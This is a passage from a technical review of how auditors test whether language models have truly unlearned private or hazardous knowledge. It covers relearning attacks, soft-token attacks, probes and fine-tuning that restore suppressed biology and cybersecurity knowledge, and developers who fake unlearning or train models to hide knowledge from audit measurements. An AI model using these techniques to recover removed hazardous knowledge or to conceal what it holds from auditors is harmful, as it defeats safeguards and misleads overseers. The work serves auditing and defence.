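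In the researchers' reference model, the least likely characters recovered no more than the normal answers did. This comparison, which Gupta and colleagues' study lacks, makes chance a poor explanation for the postcode result.

Methods that teach a model to refuse leave a different trace. Preference optimisation, one of the five methods that Hu and colleagues tested, trains the model to reply with phrases like "I don't know", but the correct answer often remains the most likely one among the permitted characters. Choosing the most likely characters reduced the error for years of birth from 82% to 3%, and for blood types from 85% to 10%. An auditor therefore has to try both the most and the least likely characters, and should do the same on a reference model or on people who were not in the model's training data.

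NPO was harder to defeat. Simple searches recovered little, but a wider search through many candidate postcodes came closer to the true ones than random guesses did. Hu and colleagues also treat NPO's 55% error on years of birth as a sign that the model had not fully forgotten them, but this is doubtful. On their scale, where a miss of 20 years or more counts as 100%, a random guess between 1975 and 2005 has an average error of about 49%.

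Although Hu and colleagues call their audit white-box, these searches use only the output probabilities. Grey-box access would be enough if the developer's interface also reported the probabilities of unlikely tokens. An interface that listed only the few most likely tokens would hide the postcode trace. A developer could also stop suppressing a postcode once its characters were about as likely as any others, which would defeat this search whether or not the information had been removed.

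Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, can also recover suppressed knowledge. Hu and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which it partly restored factual knowledge. A plausible reason is that unlearning changes many weights only slightly, and rounding can reverse small changes. On the fake private records, quantisation alone recovered little, though it helped when Hu and colleagues combined it with their searches. An auditor with the weights can try it with little effort, but a model that passes this test on private records could still fail it on general knowledge.

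### Comparing the model before and after

With access to both the original and the unlearned model, an auditor can look for what changed inside. Goel and colleagues measured how much information about the forget set survived in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether a question belongs to the forget set. Let Y be the correct label, B the original model's internal activity and U the unlearned model's. They split the information about Y as follows:

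I(Y; B) = information only in B + information in both

I(Y; U) = information only in U + information in both

The researchers call the information present in both models residual knowledge. To estimate it, they trained one probe on each model and required the two probes to make the same predictions. Better performance under this constraint indicated that the models shared more information. The method gives a lower bound, so the true amount could be higher.

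On TOFU, between 0.07 and 0.45 bits of residual knowledge remained after unlearning, depending on the method and model. Models retrained without the forget set had 0.002 or 0.003 bits. Gradient ascent left the most and RMU the least. Models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to two attacks that reverse unlearning, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.71. Results from a standard membership inference attack correlated less strongly with this vulnerability (0.24 to 0.51).

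The exact values need caution. The original model is the same for every unlearning method, so the information only in B plus the information in both should always give the same total. For the Llama model, the total is 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 with RMU. That 0.26-bit discrepancy is as large as many of the differences between methods, but too small to explain the gap between gradient ascent's 0.41 bits and the retrained model's 0.002.

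A probe could also tell that a question about Morrow belongs to the forget set without revealing her diagnosis, so a successful probe doesn't show that the answer has leaked. This may be why the two TOFU studies disagree about RMU, which had the least residual knowledge here but the most successful attacks in Gupta and colleagues' tests. The studies also used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

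Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, asked where unlearning changes a model. Their main measure is sensitivity, meaning how strongly the model's loss on a text responds to a small change in each weight. For weight i, it is

Fᵢ = average of (∂loss/∂θᵢ)² over the texts

They calculated F before and after unlearning and reported the size of the change as a percentage of the original. They did this for text on the target subject, text on neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and general text. Careful unlearning should mainly change F for text on the target subject. The table shows results for four of the twelve methods they tried, applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with WMDP as the target.

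| Method | Target subject | Neighbouring subjects | General text | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.93% | Almost no change |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | Partly localised |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | Mostly collateral |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | Destructive everywhere |

Gradient ascent made the model break down generally. WMDP accuracy fell to chance, which would look like success on that benchmark alone, but accuracy on the neighbouring subjects fell just as far, and the model became far worse at predicting ordinary text. Obliviate left the model almost unchanged. An auditor could use TRIAGE to spot both cases.

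The classes in between are less certain. RMU counts as partly localised because its change on the target was one percentage point larger than on neighbouring subjects, but the figure for neighbouring subjects has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The classes also depend on the model. RMU changed almost nothing in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its effect in a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model was mostly collateral. Across the twelve methods, the difference between target and neighbouring subjects inside the model barely correlated with the difference in accuracy (−0.13).

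Ataee and Triantafillou warn that TRIAGE does not show whether a method removed knowledge. A large change in the model could come from removing the knowledge, suppressing it, or storing it differently. A small change is also ambiguous. Most methods barely altered the models on TOFU or on MUSE's news articles. Both benchmarks test the removal of particular examples, which may require little change, so the methods could have deleted the examples cleanly or not at all.

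The third check, Representation Unlearning Verification, is meant to catch developers who fake the outputs. Zhou and colleagues first built such fakes for image classifiers. They faked the removal of a whole category by retraining only the final layer, which picks the label. They faked the removal of selected images by adding a gate that recognised those exact images and returned responses recorded for other images. The fakes passed output-based checks about 97% of the time.

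Their alternative runs both versions of a model on the images due for deletion and on an equal number of retained ones. It compares which internal units respond, the direction of the overall response, which other images produce the most similar responses, and how closely an image still resembles others of its kind. If the developer really deleted the images, these measurements should change more for the deleted images than for the retained ones. To learn how large a difference chance can produce, the auditor repeatedly shuffles which images count as deleted. The auditor accepts the claim only if the second largest of the four differences exceeds a threshold set from the shuffled results, so one unusual measurement is not enough.

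The verdicts were right 98.9% of the time for whole categories and 94.9% for selected images, and the check rejected more than 99% of the fakes. But Zhou and colleagues counted a verdict as right whenever the check accepted a model that had been through a recognised unlearning method, including approximate ones. The accuracy is therefore evidence that the check can tell a real attempt from a fake, but only weak evidence that the attempt removed the information. Even when the developer excluded only three-quarters of the requested images from training, the check accepted the model 84.2% of the time for categories and 64.7% for selected images.

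Zhou and colleagues did not test the method on language models, and it may need changes to work on them. Like the other two comparisons, it depends on the auditor receiving the genuine original model. The unlearned model it examines must also be the one that customers use.

### When the auditor recovers nothing

Recovering an unguessable fact from a model refutes the claim that it was removed, whatever the benchmark scores, but a failed attack may only have been too weak. Li and colleagues trained probes on their CUT models, and the probes identified the right answers only slightly more often than chance. They also ran an automated attack on one biology and one cybersecurity question. It got answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. They took this as evidence that the knowledge was no longer recoverable.

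Doshi and Stickland later tested a model that the same project had released, this time unlearned with RMU. Their best attempt at questioning it raised its biology score from 14.6% to 29.3%, only slightly better than guessing. An auditor who could only ask the model questions might well have concluded that the unlearning had worked. Doshi and Stickland then trained the model a little further on ordinary web text, which raised its score to 65.7%, almost exactly its score before unlearning.

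## Training the model again to see what comes back

A relearning test trains an unlearned model further to see whether supposedly removed knowledge returns. A little training on ordinary web text brought back the biology score that Doshi and Stickland could not recover by questioning the model. The training may have removed whatever was suppressing knowledge still in the weights, or the web text may have taught the model the answers again. A relearning test is useful only if it can distinguish between these explanations.

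If an auditor trains the unlearned model on Ilka Morrow's record and then asks for her birthday, the model will answer 14 March, but so would a model seeing the record for the first time. Some researchers therefore count the training steps before the answer returns, since a model should recover hidden facts faster than it learns new ones. Deeb and Roger object that such a count has no reliable baseline. If the birthday returns after 20 steps, the auditor can't tell from that number alone whether the model had retained it or just learned it. A developer can also make a model slower to train without removing anything from it.

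### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by never training on the facts they test. They take facts that the model knows and that can't be inferred from one another, and randomly split them into two groups, T and V. The developer unlearns both groups. The auditor then trains the unlearned model on T and asks about V. Since T contains no information about V, any knowledge of V must already have been in the model's weights.

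Training on T can bring back V because a model often suppresses a whole type of fact at once. If it has learned to avoid giving birthdays, practice on some people's birthdays may end the avoidance for everyone's. In symbols, the developer looks for the unlearning procedure

U* = argmin_U max_Attack E[ Accuracy_V( Attack_T( U(θ) ) ) ]

Here U(θ) is the model after the developer has unlearned both groups, Attack_T is anything an attacker can do with that model and the facts in T, and E is the average over random splits. The best procedure leaves the lowest accuracy on V after the most effective attack. Deeb and Roger used ordinary fine-tuning on T as their attack.

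They tried it with four sets of facts, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Dataset | Facts | When the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Academic questions from separate subject areas | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Random birth years for invented people | Fine-tuning |

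Each set had five parts of 157 questions. Four parts (628 questions) formed T and the fifth formed V. Many of the original 3,260 WMDP questions relied on the same facts, so Deeb and Roger kept only 785.

They compared three unlearning methods: RMU, training on random incorrect answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They set each method's strength so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on material it should keep. The unlearning used plain statements, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. The result is

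recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

The original model gets the same training because practice with the question format can raise a score by itself.

For the three sets of pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of the information was hidden rather than removed. The margin of error on each accuracy was at most about 5.5 percentage points, too small to change that conclusion. Even when Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retained material had dropped to 25%, training on T still brought back much of the supposedly unlearned information about historical dates.

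### A model that hides birthdays and one that never learned them

To check that the test could find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still contained them. They froze the second half of the model's layers and taught the birthdays to the first half until the model reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second, so the layers that had learned the birthdays did not change.

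They also made the hiding selective by asking the model to forget some people's birthdays and keep others'. Accuracy fell to 35% on the first group and 82% on the second. Training on T quickly brought accuracy on the first group back to 83%, about the same as on the birthdays the model had kept.

The opposite check used a model that had never learned the birthdays. After training on T, its best accuracy on V was 31.2% (49 of 157 questions), compared with 25% (about 39) for guessing. Some of the difference may be luck, since this was the highest score Deeb and Roger could get. Either way, training on T taught the model little or nothing about V.

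The first check covers only one way of hiding facts. Deeb and Roger expect that their test could fail if unlearning hid each fact in a separate place, since undoing the suppression of one birthday would then not restore the others. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) describes a method that partly does this. It suppresses the forget set in stages, covering a larger part each time while preserving the rest, to create several separate suppression mechanisms. Relearning one part then brings back less of the others. An auditor who draws T at random after the unlearning would probably include facts from every stage, which might overcome this defence, but random sampling would not help if every fact were hidden separately.

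### Subtracting what an untaught model would score

The recovery rate makes unlearning look less effective than it is, because even a model that knows nothing gets some answers right. Suppose that, after the same training on T, the original model scores 70% on V, the unlearned model 62% and an untaught model 31%. The raw recovery rate is 62/70, or 89%. The share of the original model's advantage over the untaught model that has come back is

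(62 − 31) / (70 − 31) = 31/39, or 79%

Both figures show that unlearning mostly failed. But if the unlearned model had scored 35%, the raw rate would be 50%, as though half the knowledge had survived, while the adjusted rate would be only 10%. Even a model that had lost all of that knowledge would have a raw rate of 44%.

For pretrained facts, the auditor rarely has an untaught model to compare with. Nobody keeps a version of Llama that lacks only its knowledge of 20th-century history, so Deeb and Roger's 88% is a raw rate. Planted facts make the adjustment much easier. In the test with 400 invented patients, the auditor could divide the 140 deleted patients into T and V, train a copy of the unlearned model on T, and ask it about V and the 100 never-trained patients. Its score on the never-trained patients is the baseline, so both scores come from the same model after the same training.

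Where a reference model exists, it can provide the baseline instead. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained unlearned TOFU models on some of the forgotten authors and asked the models about others. They counted an answer as revived if its overlap with the correct answer rose from less than half the original model's overlap to at least half after this training. They then trained the reference model the same way and subtracted its share of revived answers from the unlearned model's. They call the difference excess revival, meaning revival that ordinary learning cannot explain.

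The two models may also start from different levels. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, a benchmark for text classifiers, compares the two models' whole learning curves over 25 training updates, with and without subtracting the starting scores. If an unlearned model rises from 30% to 60% and the reference model rises from 5% to 50%, the unlearned model ends higher but gains less. According to *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026), the apparent recovery therefore depends on whether the starting scores are subtracted. An auditor should report both the final level, which shows what an attacker could get out of the model, and the gain, which shows how much of that the training added.

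### Planted facts may be easier to remove than real ones

On the birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught by fine-tuning, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. That is close to the lowest possible rate, since an untaught model scoring 31% would have a recovery rate of about 31% if the original model scored nearly 100%. The two methods may therefore have removed almost all knowledge of the birthdays, although they had left most of the pretrained knowledge in place.

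An auditor who planted facts by fine-tuning could therefore approve a method that fails on real data. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model that are easy to reverse. But according to an update to their post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, they saw the effect in only one dataset, though consistently across several runs.

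The finding also depended on removing duplicate names from the birthday list. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and training on T did recover the information. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find and replace the duplicates, after which most of the information no longer came back for two of the three methods. They do not explain why a few duplicates mattered so much. Anyone who plants records should check for repeated names before training.

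As in Chew and colleagues' comparison, the fine-tuned facts were invented and the pretrained ones were real, so the difference may not come only from when the model learned them. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, used 28,600 facts from Wikidata, a public database about the real world, and still found that pretrained and fine-tuned models respond differently to unlearning. The timing probably matters, then, but so do other details of the training:

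- *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that unlearning works better on facts that a model learned as self-contained units than on facts entangled in longer passages. A list of names and birthdays is an extreme case of the first kind.
- *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on the same four datasets in four different orders. Identical unlearning of one dataset then had different results depending on the order.

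Facts planted by fine-tuning are still useful for catching failures. If a method can't remove an isolated birthday learned in fine-tuning, it is unlikely to remove knowledge the model picked up from thousands of documents during pretraining. But removing the birthday is much weaker evidence that the method works than removing records planted in pretraining.

### Relearning from other text

Knowledge can also come back when the new training text doesn't contain it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained unlearned models on small amounts of loosely related public text. General wiki information about the Harry Potter series was enough to make a model reproduce memorised passages from the books word for word. That information doesn't include the passages, so the model must still have had them. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*,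 Łucki and colleagues (2024) reversed unlearning with very small samples of unrelated data.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined why training on unrelated text can restore erased knowledge. It used small networks that had learned logical rules, because researchers can see which weights encode each rule. The rules partly shared features. When the researchers erased one rule and then trained a network on others, its weights appeared to move back towards their original values, which restored the erased rule too. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why related text is effective, but its assumptions hold only for knowledge learned in fine-tuning.

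The form of the training text may matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies similar sentence structure as the main cause of this kind of recovery. An auditor should therefore choose text that resembles the test questions in form, as T resembles V. If nothing comes back after training on unrelated news articles, the articles may have been too different from the test questions.

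*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of training text: the forget set itself, retained material from the same field, and unrelated text. The amount of text matched the size of the forget set. In one experiment, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on retained data reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One round of training on the forget set restored it to about 77%. The other two kinds of text also restored knowledge, but more slowly.

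Xu, Yue and colleagues call forgetting "reversible" when performance returns almost to its original level. By that definition, forgetting would also count as reversible if the model had lost the forget set and then learned it again. Recovery after training on the other kinds of text, although slower, is therefore better evidence that the information had survived.

### Methods designed to resist relearning

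Researchers have since designed unlearning methods to withstand such tests. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) constrains how unlearning changes the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes a weight only when forgetting the unwanted material and keeping the rest require moving it in the same direction. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that resistance depends on which weights a method changes as well as how far it moves them.

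Several recent methods look good until someone trains the model again. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that leaked almost nothing from the smallest TOFU forget set, according to a language-model judge, but did worse after a single pass of training on the forgotten material. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) introduces LOCUS and compares it with other methods from roughly the same starting accuracy. Knowledge generally came back more slowly with LOCUS, but accuracy still rose substantially with more training, and the paper describes the recovery as delayed rather than prevented. In the TRIAGE experiments on three models, the most forgotten knowledge came back with the methods that had scored best before relearning.

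*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* reports a better result for its own method. After the researchers made a model forget four topics one after another, it still answered no questions about the first three. But the model's only further training was to unlearn the later topics, and an attacker would choose text more likely to bring the knowledge back.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report some of the most impressive results in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They repeated the T and V test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With one existing method, accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6% to 27.3% but rose back to 55.8% after training on T. The table shows accuracy (%) after they combined that method with two other techniques, one of them their own.

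| Facts | Original model | After unlearning | After training on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Historical dates | 68.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

The model lost almost none of its general knowledge. Assuming guessing scores 25%, about 20% of its original advantage over guessing remained for cybersecurity, 14% for dates and 4% for biology. These are rough estimates, because the main results do not include scores for the original model or an untaught model after training on T.

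The explanation for this resistance also makes it harder to interpret. A model's internal activity varies along many directions, a few of which account for most of the variation. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes those few, and that relearning easily changes them back because many different facts share them. Their own technique makes the changes along the minor directions instead. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change in direction k that relearning reverses is approximately

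1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T_r)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T_r is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, reversing the change takes 100 times as many steps.

By this formula, the changes are slow to reverse but not permanent. Xiao and colleagues separately argue that updates along the minor directions average out, so an attacker could not reliably reconstruct them even with unlimited training. If that is right, this kind of attack may be unable to recover the information. That still would not show that the information is gone, because an attacker who knows the technique could try something other than ordinary fine-tuning.

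Developers can also train a model to pass an audit. Song and colleagues devised a measurement that checks whether a forgotten name is among the ten words a model's middle layers most strongly suggest, even though the model doesn't output it. Of 398 public models that had undergone unlearning, 73% scored significantly higher than the reference model. Models with higher scores also recovered faster in relearning tests, although the score could not predict which facts would return. But when they trained models to lower the score, more knowledge came back after relearning. The training had only hidden the knowledge from the measurement. The relearning test exposed this, but a developer could optimise against that test too, especially if the auditor always used the same training settings.

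### Models that never learned the material

The natural comparison for all these methods is a model whose developer filtered the material out of the pretraining data. Such a model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so after training on T it should do no better on V than an untaught model.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can produce similar outputs to one that never saw the unwanted information, yet still contain that information. The researchers trained a model that had seen the information to imitate one that had not. A few steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the imitating model's apparent forgetting. An auditor who compared only the two models' answers might find no difference between them.

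*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports similar results on TOFU from fine-tuning several unlearned models on the forget set itself. The paper's own method resisted relearning better than the alternatives, including gradient ascent and NPO, but not as well as retraining without the forgotten authors. All the models received the same text, so a model that improved faster than the retrained one probably had some knowledge left.

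A filter can miss part of the material, so an auditor should give a filtered model the T and V test as well. Filtering also doesn't stop someone with the weights from later training the model on a suitable textbook. No removal method can prevent that, so an auditor shouldn't count such relearning as evidence that the removal failed.

### How much training to allow

If the auditor trains on the forget set itself, the training budget has to be small, because any model will learn the set with enough training. The T and V test allows a much larger one, because training on T for longer gives the model no information about V. The main limits are compute and the point at which the model starts to deteriorate.

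Retraining should be varied as well as long. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights, and measured accuracy after each of six passes through T. For RepNoise, a technique that makes a model harder to fine-tune, they needed a wider search, but then recovered as much from it as from the original model. They also cite evidence that another such defence fails when the attacker trains only a small number of weights. An auditor who used only one standard training setup could have passed both defences.

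Searching widely also makes a lucky score more likely. The auditor should therefore run the same search on the original model and the untaught baseline, and fix the settings to try and the pass mark beforehand. Ideally, the auditor would choose the best settings using a separate set of questions, so that V is used only once. Recording accuracy throughout the training also helps, because LOCUS might appear to succeed after a few steps but fail later. If accuracy on V is still rising when the money runs out, the auditor can report only that the model had not failed by that point.

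The right budget also depends on who might attack the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it for as long as they can afford to. For hazardous knowledge, the upper limit is the cost of teaching the same material to a model that never had it, because beyond that point an attacker gains nothing from what unlearning left behind. If a company keeps its model on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders cannot retrain it unless someone steals the weights, though they could still try prompts.

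*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that further training produces a new model instead of examining the one the developer released. Its method recovers knowledge through prompts alone, by emphasising words the unlearned model no longer attends to. Prompting is the better test of what users of a hosted model could obtain, but the objection does not affect claims about what the weights contain. If the retrained model can produce V and an untaught model given the same training cannot, the knowledge came from the released weights.

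### When resistance is the wrong goal

A model can resist relearning because unlearning has ruined it. Xu, Yue and colleagues found that repeated unlearning requests could destroy a model's performance on both forgotten and retained material, and that relearning sometimes failed to restore either. Resistance to relearning is therefore evidence that a method works only if the model is still usable.

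A model can also be too resistant to relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) aims to maximise the time needed for relearning. But if Morrow asks for deletion and later becomes a patient again, the developer may need the model to learn her new record. When the goal is privacy, the unlearned model should learn that record about as fast as the reference model does. Much faster learning suggests that traces of the old record remain, while much slower learning means that unlearning has changed something else.

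Extra resistance to retraining is valuable for hazardous knowledge in an open-weight model, even if some information remains, because it makes misuse harder. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that the information is hard enough to access. They prefer removal because developers have often overestimated how hard access was. A developer could reasonably claim that its model withstands a stated amount of retraining, but an auditor should test and report that claim separately from a claim of removal.

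The T and V test does not work for claims that a developer has removed a skill rather than a list of facts. For example, if a developer says a model can no longer write computer programs, an auditor cannot divide programming into two independent halves, because training on one half would teach the model much of the other.

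## Checking the auditor's tests on models of known status

Suppose an auditor recovers Ilka Morrow's diagnosis from an unlearned model and rejects the developer's removal claim. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same attack would produce the diagnosis from a model that was never trained on her record. If the attack succeeds on 95% of models that hold the record and 5% of those that don't, a success is 19 times as likely when the claim is false. If it succeeds on 90% of those that don't, a success is only about 1.06 times as likely when the claim is false, which makes it very weak evidence.

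Auditors can measure such rates with proficiency tests of their own, on known-status models for which a supervisor already knows the right verdict.

### Four kinds of model and the errors they reveal

The supervisor invents a set of patients, including one named Morrow, and prepares four kinds of model. The supervisor gives each one to the auditor with the same claim, that the model holds nothing from Morrow's record.

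| Model | Is the claim true? | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Never taught: trained only on other invented patients | Yes | False fail: the test supplies the facts itself or counts lucky guesses |
| Taught: trained on Morrow's record | No | False pass: the test misses even knowledge that the model gives freely |
| Hiding: taught the record, then trained not to reveal it | No | False pass: the test mistakes silence for removal |
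| Retrained: trained again on everything except her record | Yes | False fail: the test mistakes an inference, or a harmless difference in training, for a trace of the record |

The retrained model was trained on the records of the other patients at Morrow's clinic, so it may guess her doctor correctly where the never-taught model could not. An honest developer would also deliver a retrained model. The supervisor needs several hiding models made in different ways, because a test that works on the model built to hide birthdays might miss facts that another method hides separately. An ordinary unlearned model can't be used as an example of successful removal, since nobody knows whether it still holds the record.

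The supervisor should work for a body independent of both developers and auditors. They train several models of each kind with different random seeds, give them random code names, and remove file dates, training logs and other clues. They also vary how many of each kind they send, so that the auditor can't identify the last one by elimination. The auditor gets the same time and access as in a real audit, and submits a verdict on every model before the supervisor reveals the answers. This is still a declared test, meaning the auditor knows it is being tested. A blind test would need a developer willing to submit a prepared model as an ordinary case.

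### Scoring the tests that researchers already use

The closest thing to such a set is in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which trained 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on material that included 20 TOFU authors, and 30 on similar material without those authors. The material took the form of biographies in some cases and question–answer pairs in others. *OpenUnlearning* then measured how often a test scored a taught model higher than a never-taught one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The word-overlap score ROUGE reached 0.79. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same approach to models that handle images as well as text.

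Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, scored 20 tests in this way. They also checked whether each test's verdicts on unlearned models held up after one round of training on the forgotten authors. If Δ_U is the change in the test's score for the unlearned model and Δ_R is the change for the reference model, stability is

1 − |Δ_U − Δ_R| / (|Δ_U| + |Δ_R|)

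A value of 1 means that both models responded to the training identically. The table shows five of the tests.

| Test | Separates taught from never-taught models | Stability after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.900 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.234 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.907 | 0.532 |
| ROUGE with jailbreak prompts | 0.757 | 0.183 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.203 |

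The truth ratio, on which TOFU's main score depends, separated taught from never-taught models very well. But the unlearned models it classed as clean usually responded to relearning quite differently from the reference model. An auditor who had tried the truth ratio only on taught and never-taught models would not have discovered this problem. Neither study included models deliberately made to hide their knowledge of the fictitious authors, so nobody knows how often these tests would miss such a model.

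Lee and colleagues designed the Unlearning Depth Score themselves. To compute it, they run the original model on a fact targeted for unlearning and replace its internal activity at one layer with another model's. If the other model lacks the fact, the original model's confidence in the answer falls. The layer's score is the drop caused by the unlearned model's activity divided by the drop caused by the reference model's, clipped to between 0 and 1. The final score averages the layers, giving more weight to those where the reference model caused a larger drop. Like TOFU's forget quality, the method needs a reference model.

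### An attack that draws out text the model never saw

A soft-token attack is a clear example of a test that looks powerful until someone tries it on a never-taught model. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. Ordinary prompts can use only the vectors that belong to real tokens. An attacker with the weights can add extra vectors, called soft tokens, and set their numbers freely. The attacker picks a target text c and adjusts the soft tokens s, step by step, to maximise

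P(c | question, s)

Researchers had used such attacks to extract supposedly unlearned information, which seemed to show that unlearning had failed. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attack could tell models apart. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For each, they attacked the base model, which had not been trained on the TOFU authors; a version fine-tuned on all of them; and fine-tuned versions then treated with one of seven unlearning methods.

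Each attack had up to 3,000 steps to produce the correct answer. If it failed, the researchers doubled the number of soft tokens and tried again. They ran every question five times. If unlearning had worked, the attack should have needed more soft tokens on the unlearned model than on the taught one. The table shows the average number needed.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never taught | 3.07 | 3.11 |
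| Taught | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

No two models of the same type differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.509. The standard deviations were all above 3, so the experiment could have missed small differences. The result for the never-taught models doesn't depend on a significance test, because the attack made them produce the authors' details even though they had never been taught them. With 10,000 steps, it produced every answer using one or two soft tokens.

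Chen and colleagues also ran the attack on Harry Potter material, where it needed about four to six soft tokens. That comparison is less useful because it included no model known to have been trained without text about Harry Potter.

The most telling experiment used strings of random characters, which have a negligible chance of appearing in any training data. A single soft token made the model print 150 characters of such a string, and ten soft tokens produced about 400. The attack had stored the text in the soft tokens, which have ample room for it. A string of 150 characters, each drawn from 94 possibilities, contains about 980 bits. Each soft token in these models is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold about 65,000 bits.

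An auditor who failed every model that produced the target text would therefore fail an honest developer who had retrained from scratch. The problem is the same as training a model on Morrow's record and then asking for her birthday, except that the new information goes into the prompt instead of the weights. A possible repair, based on the T and V method, is to optimise one set of soft tokens on half of the deleted facts and use it to ask about the other half. Chen and colleagues did not try this. They trained a classifier to tell from the soft tokens whether a model had learned about the authors, but it did not work on unlearned models.

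### When retraining itself fails the test

Two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution, can also lead an auditor to reject an honest developer's claim. To check unlearning, the auditor compares outputs from unlearned models with outputs from retrained ones and rejects the claim if they differ by more than chance would explain.

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, built a test directly on the formal definition of unlearning. For a given ε, it looks for the largest violation,

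max over S of [ Pr(U ∈ S) − e^ε · Pr(R ∈ S) ]

where U is the output of an unlearned model, R is the output of a retrained one and S is any set of possible outputs. The test also checks the same expression with U and R exchanged. At ε = 0 any difference counts.

They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and chose ten random photographs as the forget set. For each method they produced 5,000 models and split them into ten groups of 500, so that they could run the test ten times. Two of the methods were honest retraining without the ten photographs, each with one harmless change from how the reference models were trained. One processed 256 images at a time (the batch size) instead of 128, and the other trained for half as long. The table shows how often each method failed.

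| Method | Two-sample test, ε = 0 | Two-sample test, ε = 0.1 | Relative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, larger batches | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Retrained, half as long | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The two-sample test was statistically correct, because changing the batch size changes the distribution of models. But at ε = 0.1 it was misleading as a test of removal, because it rejected honest retraining with larger batches more often than it rejected pruning, which only disables the units that respond most to the forget set.

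As a remedy, Ribero and colleagues propose the relative test in the last column, which adds the original model to the comparison. It rejects the claim only if the unlearned models are significantly closer to the original ones than to the retrained ones. Both kinds of honest retraining passed every time. The other results are not a ranking of the unlearning methods, because the researchers used simplified versions of them.

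The relative test solves the false-fail problem, but its rate of false passes is unknown. Only the retrained models had a known status, and nobody established whether the random-label models, which passed, had lost the photographs. The standard is also low, since a developer who properly retrained 55% of the time and returned the original model unchanged the other 45% would pass. The resulting distribution would be closer to the retrained one than to the original. And because the test's default result is a pass, an auditor with too little data will tend to pass every developer.

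Training 5,000 copies of a large language model is infeasible, so an auditor could instead compare many answers from one unlearned model and one retrained model. But Ribero (2026) notes in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* that separating a real violation from noise in a large model takes so many samples that the test requires a great deal of computation. A precaution that takes less computation is to include retrained models with different batch sizes and training lengths in the known-status set, because a test that fails them is measuring something other than removal.

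### Blind auditing exercises

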